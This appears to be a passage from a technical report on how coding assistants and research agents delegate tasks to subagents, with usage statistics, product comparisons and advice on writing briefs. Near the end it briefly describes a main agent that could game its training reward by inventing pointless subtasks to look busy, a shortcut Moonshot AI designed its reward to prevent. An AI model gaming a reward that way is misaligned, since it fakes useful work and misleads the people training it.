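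Gemini CLI's main agent delegates a task when it matches a subagent's description. According to Google's documentation, each subagent appears to the main agent as a separate tool, so a question about how the login system works may lead it to call `codebase_investigator`. The user can also begin a message with @ and a subagent's name, which adds a note encouraging the main agent to use that subagent, but the main agent still makes the tool call. Another built-in subagent, `generalist`, has the same tools as the main agent and suits long tasks such as fixing errors across many files. A third answers questions about Gemini CLI itself, and a fourth, off by default, controls a web browser.

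Users define their own subagents in text files much like Claude Code's. A subagent gets all the main agent's tools and the same model unless its file limits or changes them. By default it must stop after 30 turns or ten minutes. In the login example, a subagent that opened forty files, one per turn, would reach the 30-turn limit before it found the bug, so a broad search needs a higher limit. Subagents can't start others, even if their file grants them every tool. Google says this is to prevent endless loops and excessive token use.

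Gemini CLI can also apply permission rules to a subagent by name. Google's example rule allows the `pr-creator` subagent to push code to a shared repository without asking the user, and does not apply to any other agent. In Claude Code, by contrast, an approval given to a subagent for the rest of the session also covers the main agent.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, also starts subagents automatically. Its launch post introduced default subagents for researching code and running parallel work, and said users could define others with their own prompts, tools and models. In March 2026, Cursor listed three built-in types, Explore, Bash and Browser, but by September it listed only Explore and Browser. Cursor says it designed the built-in types after analysing conversations that had reached the limit of the context window. A browser, for example, produces long page descriptions and screenshots,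 but the main agent may need only one line from them.

Cursor's Explore subagent uses a faster model by default so that many searches can run in parallel. Claude Code's Explore used to run on a small model, but Anthropic has changed it to use the main agent's model in most cases.

In Cursor, the main agent can wait for a subagent or let it run in the background. It is less clear whether subagents can start other subagents. A user in the forum thread *Cursor 2.4* quotes Cursor's documentation as stating that custom subagents can, because they inherit the tool for doing so. But when the user asked one subagent to start another, it didn't. The test used a single small model, which may not have followed the instruction.

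GitHub Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, got subagents in a preview version in October 2025. GitHub (2025) described them as a way to delegate focused tasks, such as research, that don't depend on the main chat. The stated benefit was again that the main context stays smaller.

Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three built-in types of subagent. According to Moonshot AI, `coder` is the default and can edit files and run commands, `explore` only reads, and `plan` prepares changes. Each receives a task description, works in its own context and returns its conclusions, but can't talk to the user.

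Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents*, an earlier version of the documentation, lists the tools of each subagent type and states that subagents cannot launch other subagents. The `explore` type had no tool for writing files, but it did have a shell. Unless something else restricted its commands, it could still change files through the shell, as Anthropic's sample reviewer could. The `plan` type had no shell, so it was the safer choice for a search that must not change anything.

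### Open-source agents

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version. It classifies the agents along 12 dimensions, such as how they choose the next step and how they shorten a long conversation. It leaves out general platforms for coordinating several agents, as well as Claude Code and Cursor, whose code is not public.

Rombaut describes delegation as an emerging "first-class tool", meaning that the model delegates by calling a tool, just as it does to read a file. This only works if the model can call tools. Aider, one of the 13, gives its model no tools and relies on the user to find the right files. Agentless runs a fixed series of steps for finding and repairing a bug, so its model never decides what to do next. Seven of the 13 are built mainly around the simple loop described at the start of this report, and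 adding subagents to it requires little more than one new tool.

Rombaut found that the agents give their models similar tools. Every agent that gives its model some autonomy lets it read, search, edit and run code. The agents differ in how they shorten the context and how they divide work among several models. In the AORCHESTRA paper's terms, open-source developers largely agree on *T* (tools) but not on *C* (context) or *M* (model). The commercial products also differ on context and model when they start a subagent.

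Few projects seem to customise their subagents. In a study cited by Rombaut, Galster and colleagues examined 2,926 GitHub repositories and found that developers rarely use subagent definitions. For most users, then, delegation works according to the vendor's defaults.

### Where products agree and differ

The table compares those defaults. The entries for Codex's starting context and Cursor's nesting rest on users' accounts.

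| | Who decides to delegate | Starting context | Tools and model | Can subagents start others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Main agent or user | Fresh, except for forks | Most of the main agent's tools and its model, unless changed | Yes, down to the third layer |
| Codex | User or project instructions; with Ultra, also the main agent | Copy of the conversation in the newer version | The main agent's, unless changed | Not by default in May 2026 |
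| Responses API | Main agent, guided by the developer | As much as the main agent passes on | Always the main agent's | Yes, without a fixed limit |
| Gemini CLI | Main agent or user | Separate | The main agent's, unless changed | No |
| Cursor | Main agent or user | Separate | The main agent's tools, unless changed; faster model for Explore | Custom subagents, according to the documentation |
| Kimi Code | Main agent | Separate | Tools depend on the type | No, in the earlier documentation |

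All six give the subagent its own conversation and send the main agent only a final message rather than the full conversation. Most include a subagent type for exploring code, and the main agent usually chooses a type by reading short descriptions. A team that switches products can therefore reuse much of the text in its subagent definitions.

Starting context is the difference most likely to surprise such a team. In Claude Code, a defined reviewer starts without the conversation history, but in the newer version of Codex it may start with the whole conversation unless the user asks for a subagent without history.

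Vendors also differ in how much control they give the model. Google does not let subagents start their own subagents. In May, OpenAI advised Codex users to keep to one layer of subagents, because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new ones, yet its Responses API has no limit on depth. At an ordinary setting, a Codex user pays for subagents only if a person has requested them or a project file includes an instruction to use them. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, the main agent can start subagents at any time, so a user who wants to control the cost has to restrict delegation in advance.

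## What subagents are asked to do, and how often

Vendors recommend subagents for many tasks, but measuring how often coding assistants use them requires logs of real sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample with a direct count, almost 18,000 sessions collected from public software projects up to September 2026. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and in 48% of those, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

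*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) counts subagent use by request instead of by session. It covers the logs of one engineer who used Claude Code from 9 June to 18 August 2026 on three software products, two research projects and a customer's project. A request is the engineer's prompt plus everything the assistant did before the next prompt. The main agent delegated 123 tasks, but it called subagents in only 44 of 746 requests (5.9%). It answered 342 requests without using any tool, and it called subagents in 11% of the other 404.

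The two results are compatible. Sessions in SWE-chat contain about 13 prompts on average. If every prompt had a 5.9% chance of leading to a delegation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one delegation in a session of 13 prompts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.059)^{13} \approx 0.55$$

This check is rough, because session lengths vary widely and delegations probably cluster, but it explains how delegation can be rare per request and still occur in about half of all sessions.

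Neither sample represents developers in general. Everyone in SWE-chat had installed a logging tool from the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The dataset omits sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. Vartziotis and colleagues studied a single engineer and left out project folders with fewer than about a million tokens, so their trace favours heavier use. Their counts don't separate delegations the engineer asked for from those the main agent chose.

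### Delegation as a share of tool calls

Other logs give only upper limits on delegation's share of tool calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, mostly from their own research work. In Claude Code, three tools, for running commands, reading files and editing them, accounted for more than 80% of calls. In Codex, the top three accounted for 95%. Delegation therefore made up less than 20% of calls in Claude Code and at most 5% in Codex, and those remainders also include calls to dozens of other tools.

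*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's servers, nearly all of them Copilot. The paper counts delegation in a leftover category with planning, memory and browser use, and the whole category makes up about 2.6% of tool calls. Copilot averaged 45.6 calls per session, so it delegated at most 1.2 times per session on average, and probably less. The sample covers public repositories with at least ten stars, from May 2025 to September 2026, so it mixes early versions of Copilot with recent ones.

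In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues put 5.7% of all tool calls in a category named "agent". That category also includes the tools for creating and updating items on a task list, so the share of delegations must be lower.

Even an exact share of tool calls would understate how much work subagents do, because one Agent call can start a long run. In the engineer's trace, delegations were about 3% of the tool calls in the main conversations, but the subagents they started made at least 1,438 of the 5,161 recorded model calls, or 28%. The real share is somewhat higher, because nine background subagents left no usable record. A user who looks only at the main conversation will miss most of this activity. The section "What subagents cost" covers its effect on token counts.

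### What each type does

Of the 123 delegations in the trace, 106 ran in the foreground, which means the main agent waited for the report. All 106 went to one of Claude Code's three main built-in types:

| Type | Completed runs | Median duration | Model calls per run, on average | File edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 57 | 107 seconds | 15.6 | 0 |
| General-purpose | 38 | 56 seconds | 6.8 | 41 |
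| Plan | 11 | 577 seconds | 16.6 | 0 |

More than half of the runs were searches. Explore, whose tools are read-only, spent 49% of its tool calls on reading and 20% on searching. The forty-file run in the earlier login example would have been long by this engineer's standards.

General-purpose subagents, the only one of the three types meant to edit, made all 41 edits, or about one per run. These edits added 282 lines and removed 202. The main agent wrote most of the code. Editing was its most frequent activity in 105 requests, so it must have made at least 105 edits, and probably many more. This engineer's subagents mainly gathered information.

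Plan was the rarest type and the slowest, with a median of almost ten minutes. It also had the highest median token count, at 78,000, though that figure comes from the main conversation's log, which leaves out most of a subagent's work. Plan runs made only slightly more model calls than Explore runs, so the number of steps doesn't explain why they took five times as long. Recorded durations can include time spent waiting, and with only eleven Plan runs, a few slow ones can raise the median. Two Plan runs and four general-purpose runs lasted more than an hour. The longest delegation in the trace took 21 hours, and Vartziotis and colleagues treat it as stalled.

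Most of the subagents' model calls in the trace ran on the small model Haiku 4.5, and none of the 106 runs was a fork. Claude Code now has different defaults for Explore's model and for forks, so some of this profile will have changed.

The open-source agent OpenCode also divides work into searching, planning and general tasks, as Anthropic does. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode comes with a read-only explore agent, a general agent, and a plan agent that can edit only its plan files. But people may use similar types of agent differently, and a profile as detailed as this one exists for only one engineer using one product.

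The main agent called a subagent most often when the engineer asked for a review, in 8 of 34 requests (24%). This fits Anthropic's advice to have finished work reviewed in a fresh context. With only 34 requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 40%. The labels for the type of request are also uncertain, because Vartziotis and colleagues assigned them by searching for keywords in the prompts and did not check the results by hand. In six other review requests, the main agent loaded a skill instead of calling a subagent, and the paper's breakdown of tool use counts that as delegation too.

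### Model, harness and task

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, produced far higher rates. Coding agents had three attempts at each of 124 questions about large codebases. One question was why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes forwards replies to the wrong user. To answer it fully, an agent has to find the relevant code, run the application, send test messages and record where they end up. Raghavendra and colleagues expected such questions to benefit more from delegation than the benchmark's other tasks, because an agent can explore several parts of a codebase in parallel.

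| Model | Harness | Attempts with a subagent | Subagents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 96.5% | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 98.9% | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 0.3% | 0.00 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages describe early 2026 rather than current products. The comparison can still help us work out what drives delegation.

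The model's effect is clearest in the comparison between Opus and Sonnet, which ran in the same harness on the same questions. Both delegated almost every time, but Opus started more than twice as many subagents. A team that changes only its model may therefore see the number of subagents change.

The gap between Claude and Gemini is much larger but harder to interpret. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that the Gemini models also had a delegation tool. Google built that tool, `codebase_investigator`, for exactly this kind of question, so a lack of suitable tools can't explain the gap. But Claude Code and Gemini CLI give their models different standing instructions and describe their tools differently. The comparison did not run both families of models in the same harness with the same delegation tool, so it can't separate the model's effect from the harness's.

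The harness clearly affects delegation in Codex. In the experiments in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), subagents could start only if the prompt included a sentence permitting them. So at Codex's ordinary settings, the delegation rate depends mostly on how often people or project files ask for subagents. The 48% figure from SWE-chat applies only to Claude Code.

Claude Code delegated in more than 96% of attempts in the benchmark, but in at most 27% of the engineer's requests to explain or clarify something. The engineer's trace includes 154 such requests, and the assistant called no tool at all in 112 of them. The difference could come from the models, since the engineer also used newer ones such as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but a more likely reason is that the questions came at different points in the conversation. Each benchmark attempt began with an empty conversation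 and an unfamiliar repository. The engineer's questions usually came in the middle of a session, and half of the model calls in the trace had more than about 153,000 tokens of context. By then the main agent had often already read the relevant files, and a subagent would have had to read them again.

Benchmark rates are a poor guide to everyday use. A developer who starts a new session for every question will probably see more subagents than one who keeps a single session open all day, even with the same model and harness. Teams that use Claude Code can measure their own rate by counting the subagent conversations it saves.

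Good answers also did not require a high delegation rate. GPT-5.4 scored highest on these questions, at 40.8%, in a version of Codex that had no tool for starting subagents in this test. Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.2%. The models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against subagents, but it does show that the number of subagents can't be used to measure thoroughness.

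### Subagents that teams define themselves

Few projects write their own subagent definitions. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) have since published an extended version of the repository survey that Rombaut cites, *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*. After removing false matches, they had 2,853 GitHub repositories that contained configuration files for AI coding tools in February 2026. Of these, 131 (4.6%) contained subagent definitions, 450 in total, while 91% had a file of general project instructions such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

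Half of the 131 repositories had at most two subagents, and the most in any repository was 17. Repositories with subagents were somewhat more likely to also have saved commands and skills, which suggests that a small group of teams customises its tools heavily while most teams write one instruction file and nothing else.

Galster and colleagues did not classify the 450 subagents by purpose. Their one example of a file name, `reviewer.md`, matches the most common advice but doesn't show how common reviewers are. The other evidence on roles comes from built-in types, which probably receive most delegations, since few repositories define subagents but about half of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat use them. This is an inference from two different samples, because SWE-chat doesn't break its figure down by type.

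The survey misses some definitions. Subagents saved in a developer's home directory never appear in a repository. Codex and Gemini CLI had no project files for subagents when the survey took place, so the count covers only Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. Galster and colleagues also sampled only established projects, created before 2024 and with at least 271 commits and two contributors. Newer projects built around coding agents from the start may well define more subagents. The count could also overstate use, because a definition in a repository doesn't prove that anyone runs it.

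None of the repositories contained notes saved by a subagent through Claude Code's `memory` setting. Some developers may keep these notes on their own machines, which the survey couldn't cover.

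## Deciding what to delegate and writing the brief

Claude Code and Codex both give their main agent written rules for delegation. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints both sets in full, as of 23 October 2026. Anthropic's default is "When in doubt, don't spawn." It warns the main agent that the brief and the report both lose detail, and that neither agent can tell what the other missed. A subagent's mistakes also sound as confident as its findings.

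### Four questions

Together with Anthropic's guides for users, these rules suggest four questions, in this order:

1. Can a subagent finish the task without asking anyone anything? If not, the main agent should work inline, meaning in the main conversation.
2. Will the task produce a lot of output that the main agent doesn't need? If not, work inline, unless an independent review would help or the task is long enough to run alongside other work.
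3. Does the next step wait on the result? If so, work inline, unless the output is bulky enough to justify the wait.
4. Does the subagent need knowledge that exists only in the conversation? If a few sentences can supply it, start a fresh subagent. If not, use a fork, except for an independent review, which always needs a fresh context.

Applied to the login example, they give these answers:

| Task | Decision | Reason |
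|---|---|---|
| Find out why the login test fails | Fresh subagent | Forty files to read and two sentences of background, which justifies the wait |
| Correct line 88 and rerun the test | Inline | One small edit, and the next step depends on it |
| Look for the same mistake in other settings | Fresh subagent in the background | A lot of reading, and the correction doesn't depend on it |
| Review the finished correction | Fresh subagent | The reviewer shouldn't start with the author's reasoning |
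| Write tests for behaviour the user has discussed for an hour | Fork | The details are all over the conversation |
| Adjust the login page while the user comments | Inline | Every step needs the user |

Few short tasks contain anything to hand off. Park and colleagues used a model to identify which earlier steps each step depended on in a set of benchmark runs. In runs with fewer than 25,000 tokens of context, an average of 1.3 steps could have run in parallel at any point, so a short task is close to a single chain in which each step needs the one before. In runs with more than 100,000 tokens, the average was 2.7. Anthropic also recommends using the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share much of the same context, because separate subagents would have to pass all of it along.

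In the same runs, agents later used only 27% of the tokens their tools returned, and they never used 36% of the outputs at all. Park and colleagues counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. This measure overstates the waste, since a file that rules out a possible cause counts as unused. Anthropic suggests delegating a task that involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. Under Claude Code's rules, the main agent itself should handle anything that takes only a few tool calls.

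A second opinion can be worth having even when it produces little output. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, offers a rule for when it pays:

$$p \times L > C$$

*p* is the probability that the reviewer finds a problem the main agent missed, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *C* is the cost of the review. If *p* is 5% and a missed bug would take four hours to repair, the review is worth up to 12 minutes of someone's time. *C* should include the time people spend on false alarms, which the slides leave out. Nobody knows *p* exactly, but it falls towards zero if the reviewer gets the same account as the main agent and repeats the same work. Under Anthropic's rules, the main agent should therefore give a reviewer the code but not its own conclusion, because an agent that receives a hypothesis tends to confirm it.

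The best way to choose between a fresh subagent and a fork is to try writing the brief. If it is clear but would run to several pages, a fork avoids the need to write it all out. Anthropic also recommends forks for trying several approaches from the same starting point. If the brief is unclear, the main agent hasn't worked out the task well enough to hand it off, and a fork would have the same problem. A question about something already in the conversation needs neither a fresh subagent nor a fork. In Claude Code, the user can ask it with the `/btw` command, which has no access to tools and leaves the answer out of the history.

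### Keeping the blocking task

OpenAI's rules for Codex require the main agent to make a short plan before it delegates, separating the tasks that block its next step from "sidecar" tasks, which are needed but can run in parallel. It does the blocking tasks itself, hands off sidecar tasks and carries on with other work. It should wait for a subagent only when it can't continue without the result, and it shouldn't repeat a task it has handed off.

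Suppose correcting line 88 takes five minutes, searching the other settings takes four, and each handover adds one. A single agent needs nine minutes for both. If it hands off the search and makes the correction in the meantime, it needs five or six. If it hands off the correction and waits for the result before starting the search, it needs ten.

OpenAI's rule makes sense when the aim is speed. Anthropic's rules put more weight on keeping the main agent's context clean, so they recommend delegating any question that means reading across several files, with no exception for answers the main agent needs next. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) presents a harness built on Claude Code to save money, in which a frontier model leads the work and the subagents run on a small model on local hardware. The harness instructs the frontier model to wait for its subagents, so the expensive model takes fewer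 steps.

A user in a hurry should therefore run blocking tasks in the main conversation. A user who cares more about context or cost can delegate those that involve enough reading.

The products also differ in which work the main agent is told to delegate. For coding, OpenAI tells the main agent to prefer delegating small, well-defined code changes over read-only analysis, as long as no two agents change the same files. Gu and Lin tell theirs to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself, which is safer when the subagent runs on a weaker model.

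### How many subagents to start

Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, according to the company's own account, which Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes at length. Anthropic then added rules to the main agent's prompt that match the effort to the question. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* gives the figures:

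| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | Possibly more than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure |

A comparison therefore gets between 20 and 60 tool calls in total. Anthropic published these rules in June 2025 for much weaker models, so the numbers are only a starting point. But the rules tie the number of subagents to how many separate things there are to find out, not to how important the question sounds. As a similar safeguard, OpenAI's rules for Codex don't count a request for depth or thoroughness as permission to start subagents.

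Even with the right number of subagents, vague briefs can lead to misdirected or duplicated work. Anthropic's main agent at first wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 chip shortage, while two others ran almost the same searches about supply chains in 2025, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. All three had followed the brief, which didn't specify a period or what the others were covering. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

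### The parts of a brief

For coding work, it helps to split Anthropic's four items further and to add known facts and a success test. A complete brief then has seven parts, and leaving one out tends to cause a particular kind of failure:

| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Question | The subagent reports things that are true but don't help |
| Known facts | It repeats finished work or follows leads the main agent has ruled out |
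| Files or sources in scope | It searches everything, including generated files and other people's libraries |
| Permitted actions | It repairs a bug that the main agent only wanted it to find |
| Report format | It returns an essay, or a verdict without evidence |
| Success test | It stops at the first plausible answer |
| When to stop | It keeps looking for something that doesn't exist |

A long list of known facts can do harm in a brief. Under Anthropic's rules, the main agent should state the goal and what it has ruled out, but point to files instead of retyping them. This is because, according to UT Austin, source links, qualifications and open questions are the first things lost each time a model retells something. If an error log is relevant, the brief should give its path and perhaps the one line that matters. It should also separate what the main agent has checked from what it only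 suspects.

A subagent can still take actions that its brief does not permit. An instruction such as "do not edit files" is enough when a mistake would be easy to undo. Otherwise, the subagent's tool list should leave out any tool that could perform the action.

The success test is the easiest part of a brief to forget. Soldani's version of a brief has four elements (outcome, context, boundaries and evidence), and the success test falls under evidence. UT Austin recommends that the subagent's report also list the commands it ran and any open questions, so that the reader can reject bad work before building on it.

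A stopping rule needs a limit on time or turns as well as a goal. Some of Anthropic's early research subagents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. In UT Austin's sample brief, about a schedule that fails to update, the subagent must stop after 12 minutes or as soon as it has one possible cause that a test could disprove. In Claude Code, the `maxTurns` setting can enforce a similar limit. Less is lost at the limit if the brief asks for partial results, because they show the main agent what the subagent did not get to.

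### A poor brief and a better one

In the login example, the main agent now knows about line 88 and is about to correct it. Other settings may have the same problem, so it hands off a search for them. A careless brief might look like this:

```text
Check the rest of the codebase for the same timeout bug and fix
anything you find. Be thorough.
```

The subagent starts with a fresh context that doesn't identify the bug. It would probably search for "timeout" and get hundreds of matches, many in network code unrelated to the settings file. It would then have to guess which values are wrong, and it might raise limits that someone had set low on purpose. It could also find line 88 and edit it at the same time as the main agent.

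"Be thorough" gives the subagent no point at which to stop. Its report might be "Reviewed all timeouts and fixed three issues". The main agent couldn't check that without opening the files itself, and then the delegation would have saved nothing. A better brief supplies what is missing:

```text
Question: Which duration settings does our code read in the wrong unit?

`config/settings.toml` gives all durations in minutes, but line 88 of `src/auth/session.ts` reads `session_lifetime` as milliseconds, so login tokens expire immediately. I am correcting that line now.

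Scope: every duration in config/settings.toml, including
session_lifetime, and all code under src/ that reads one. Skip vendor/.

Allowed: read and search. Do not edit files.

Report in at most 200 words. For each place that reads a duration, give the setting, file and line, and mark it "right", "wrong" or "unclear". Quote the code for every "wrong".

The subagent succeeds if its report includes every duration in the settings file. It should follow each value to where the code uses it, because a variable's name does not prove its unit.

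Stop: after 40 tool calls. List any settings you have not checked.
```

The main agent can check the report quickly. It compares the list with the settings file to see whether anything is missing, then opens the few lines marked "wrong".

This brief deliberately omits the first subagent's unconfirmed report that no other code uses `session_lifetime`, because the new subagent might just agree with it. The brief instead includes the setting in the search without comment, so the main agent gets an independent check with almost no extra work.

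The subagent type also matters. Anthropic tells the main agent that Explore reads excerpts instead of whole files, and that it locates code but doesn't review it. This task involves judging whether a unit is right, so the general-purpose type fits better. But that type can edit files, so a team that often runs such searches could define a read-only type for them.

### Two models' briefs for the same task

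Gu and Lin print the first briefs that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the same job, each for a subagent running on a small model. The job, taken from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, is to add module-loading options to the interpreter for the ABS programming language.

GPT-6.1-Sol wrote a brief of about 40 words. It told the subagent to inspect the module loader, its cache, the tests and a few other things without editing anything. It asked for the files and functions to change and the relevant test commands, in at most 150 words with paths and line numbers. The brief covered scope, permitted actions and report format but left out the new options, so the subagent had to work out which code to change without knowing what the change was for.

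Opus wrote a longer brief, which Gu and Lin shorten in print. It begins with the repository's folder, its programming language and what the program does, and limits the request to facts. It then lists specific questions, such as how the `require` function finds a file and which variable holds the module cache. The subagent could answer these without knowing about the new options, because Opus kept the decision about what to change for itself. The list also works as a success test, since a missing answer is easy to spot. Neither brief, as printed, includes a stopping point.

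The Opus brief is better by the seven-part standard, but the experiment can't show that it led to better software. Gu and Lin didn't swap the briefs between the models, and both models solved at least as many tasks with the small-model subagents as they did alone.

Across the benchmark, Opus's briefs averaged about 130 words and GPT-6.1-Sol's about 45. The two models also delegate at different times, which probably explains part of this difference, since a request to explain unfamiliar code needs more words than a request to run some tests. Opus's subagents took 59% of their steps before Opus made its first edit, when it was still learning the code. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the share was 25%.

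The two briefs may be similar because of Gu and Lin's instruction rather than the models' default behavior. The instruction, in a CLAUDE.md file, calls for reports of at most 150 words with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. GPT-6.1-Sol copied the word limit, and Opus raised it to 200. The main agent normally writes the brief, but users can add a few lines to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md requiring every brief to include a scope, a report format and a stopping rule.

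Even a request to run tests can benefit from an extra sentence. In a later brief, Opus asked its subagent to check whether each failing test outside the new test files also failed on the base branch, the version of the code without the change. Without that check, the main agent could have spent time fixing faults that predated its work.

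## Research assistants that search in parallel

Web research suits subagents better than most programming does, because nearly all of it is reading. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gave the first detailed account of a research product that uses subagents, the Claude app's Research feature.

### From a question to a cited report

Anthropic's example is a request to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. According to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, there are 65 such companies, so a single agent needs at least 65 searches in a row, plus a few hundred follow-ups for ambiguous names. If each company takes five tool calls and 8,000 tokens of reading, the whole job takes 325 calls and 520,000 tokens, more than twice the 200,000-token context window Anthropic was working with.

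The main agent first plans an approach and saves the plan outside the context window, so the plan isn't lost if the system truncates a conversation that has outgrown the window. The main agent also does any quick preliminary research itself. Here it must find the list of 65 companies before it can divide them up.

It then starts several subagents at once, usually three to five. With five, each gets 13 companies and a brief with the parts described in the previous section. All five briefs should give the same date, since boards change during the year.

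Each subagent searches in its own context, and thirteen companies come to 104,000 tokens, which fits there. After each search, the subagent notes what it has found, revises its view and chooses the next search based on what is missing. According to the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions chose pages written to rank high in search engines over better sources further down, such as academic PDFs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts. In this example, a company's own filing should count for more than a business directory.

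The subagents report their lists, and the main agent merges them. At 150 tokens per company, the five reports add about 10,000 tokens to its context. The main agent can then check the reports against its list of 65 companies and launch another subagent for any that are missing. In the 2025 system, the main agent waited until every subagent had finished, so one slow subagent delayed the whole report.

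Finally, a separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the collected documents to find the passage that supports each claim, according to ZenML. If a subagent supplied a director's name from the model's memory, there should be no passage to cite, which gives the system a chance to catch the error.

### What the 2025 figures measure

On Anthropic's internal research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the main agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative improvement, so a single-agent score of 40 would correspond to a team score of about 76. Anthropic did not publish the two actual scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a language model graded the answers for factual accuracy, source quality and tool use.

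The multi-agent system and the single agent had unequal token budgets. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. These are general averages, not measurements from the evaluation, but they suggest that the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic reported no test that gave a single agent the larger budget, so the results don't show how much of the 90.2% improvement came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

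Another of Anthropic's results suggests that the extra tokens mattered a lot. On BrowseComp, the set of hard web-search questions, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. This is a correlation on a different benchmark, so it doesn't prove that any given agent would improve by using more tokens. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did.

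The reported time saving of up to 90% on complex questions has a similar problem, because it combines the effects of two changes. Anthropic ran subagents in parallel and let each one call three or more tools at once, which a single agent can also do.

In 2025, a larger token budget alone would not have been enough to find the board members, because the reading did not fit in one context window. Separate contexts gave the system room for the extra tokens. Some current models accept more than a million tokens, so the window no longer rules out a single agent for a job of this size. But the agent would still have half a million tokens of similar-looking lists in its context, and this kind of clutter causes context rot.

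### Research modes in 2026

Users of today's research modes can't always tell whether subagents do the searching. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, for example, doesn't mention subagents. It describes multiple searches "that build on each other", across the web and connected accounts such as Gmail, and an answer with citations after some minutes. It also warns that Research can use up a plan's limits faster. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends ordinary web search for questions that take only one or two tool calls.

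Claude Code's `/deep-research` command is more explicitly parallel. According to *How to Use Claude Deep Research for Cited, Multi-Source Reports*, a software vendor's guide, the command makes Claude Code write a script that starts subagents, has them search independently, and cross-checks their findings.

OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* doesn't mention subagents either. It focuses on what the user can control. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before any searching starts. In the board example, the user could correct the date or the list of companies at this stage, before the assistant makes hundreds of calls using the wrong ones. The user can also restrict the search to particular websites, interrupt the run to change its focus, and afterwards read an activity history alongside the cited report.

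Google offers developers the same kind of plan review. Its *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists two versions, one built for speed and the other, called Deep Research Max, built for the most complete results. Both run in the background and take several minutes. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes the process as planning, searching several sources, iterating and writing the output.

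Moonshot AI launched Agent Swarm in January 2026 with the Kimi K2.5 model, promising up to 100 subagents and over 1,500 tool calls per task (*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*). Kimi K2.6 raised these limits in April to 300 subagents and over 4,000 calls, and the swarm now runs on Kimi K3. In one demonstration in Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the main agent started 300 subagents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Swarm tasks use significantly more of a subscriber's credits than standard ones.

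### Training the main agent to divide the work

Anthropic steered its 2025 system mainly by rewriting prompts. Moonshot AI instead trains the main agent with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and adjusts the model to produce more of them. The subagents stay unchanged during this training. If both improved together, it would be hard to tell whether a better result came from better delegation or better searching.

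The reward has three parts: the quality of the final result, how much work really ran in parallel, and how many subtasks the subagents completed. Moonshot AI designed it to prevent two shortcuts. A main agent could hand everything to one subagent, or it could invent pointless subtasks to look busy. To measure speed, Moonshot AI counts only the slowest subagent at each stage. If subagent *i* takes *s*ᵢₜ steps in stage *t*, the count of critical steps is

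$$\sum_t \max_i s_{it}$$

Splitting a stage into more subtasks lowers this number only if the slowest one gets shorter.

Moonshot AI reports that the swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and takes 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps in large-scale searches. On BrowseComp the reduction was only about 40%, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.7 times. A BrowseComp question has one short answer that must be found from several clues, so there is less work to divide than in a search across 100 YouTube niches.

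Moonshot AI reports BrowseComp accuracy of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, but gives no model name or token count. These figures probably come from an earlier model or a different set-up, because other researchers list Kimi K2.5 at 78.4% on the same benchmark.

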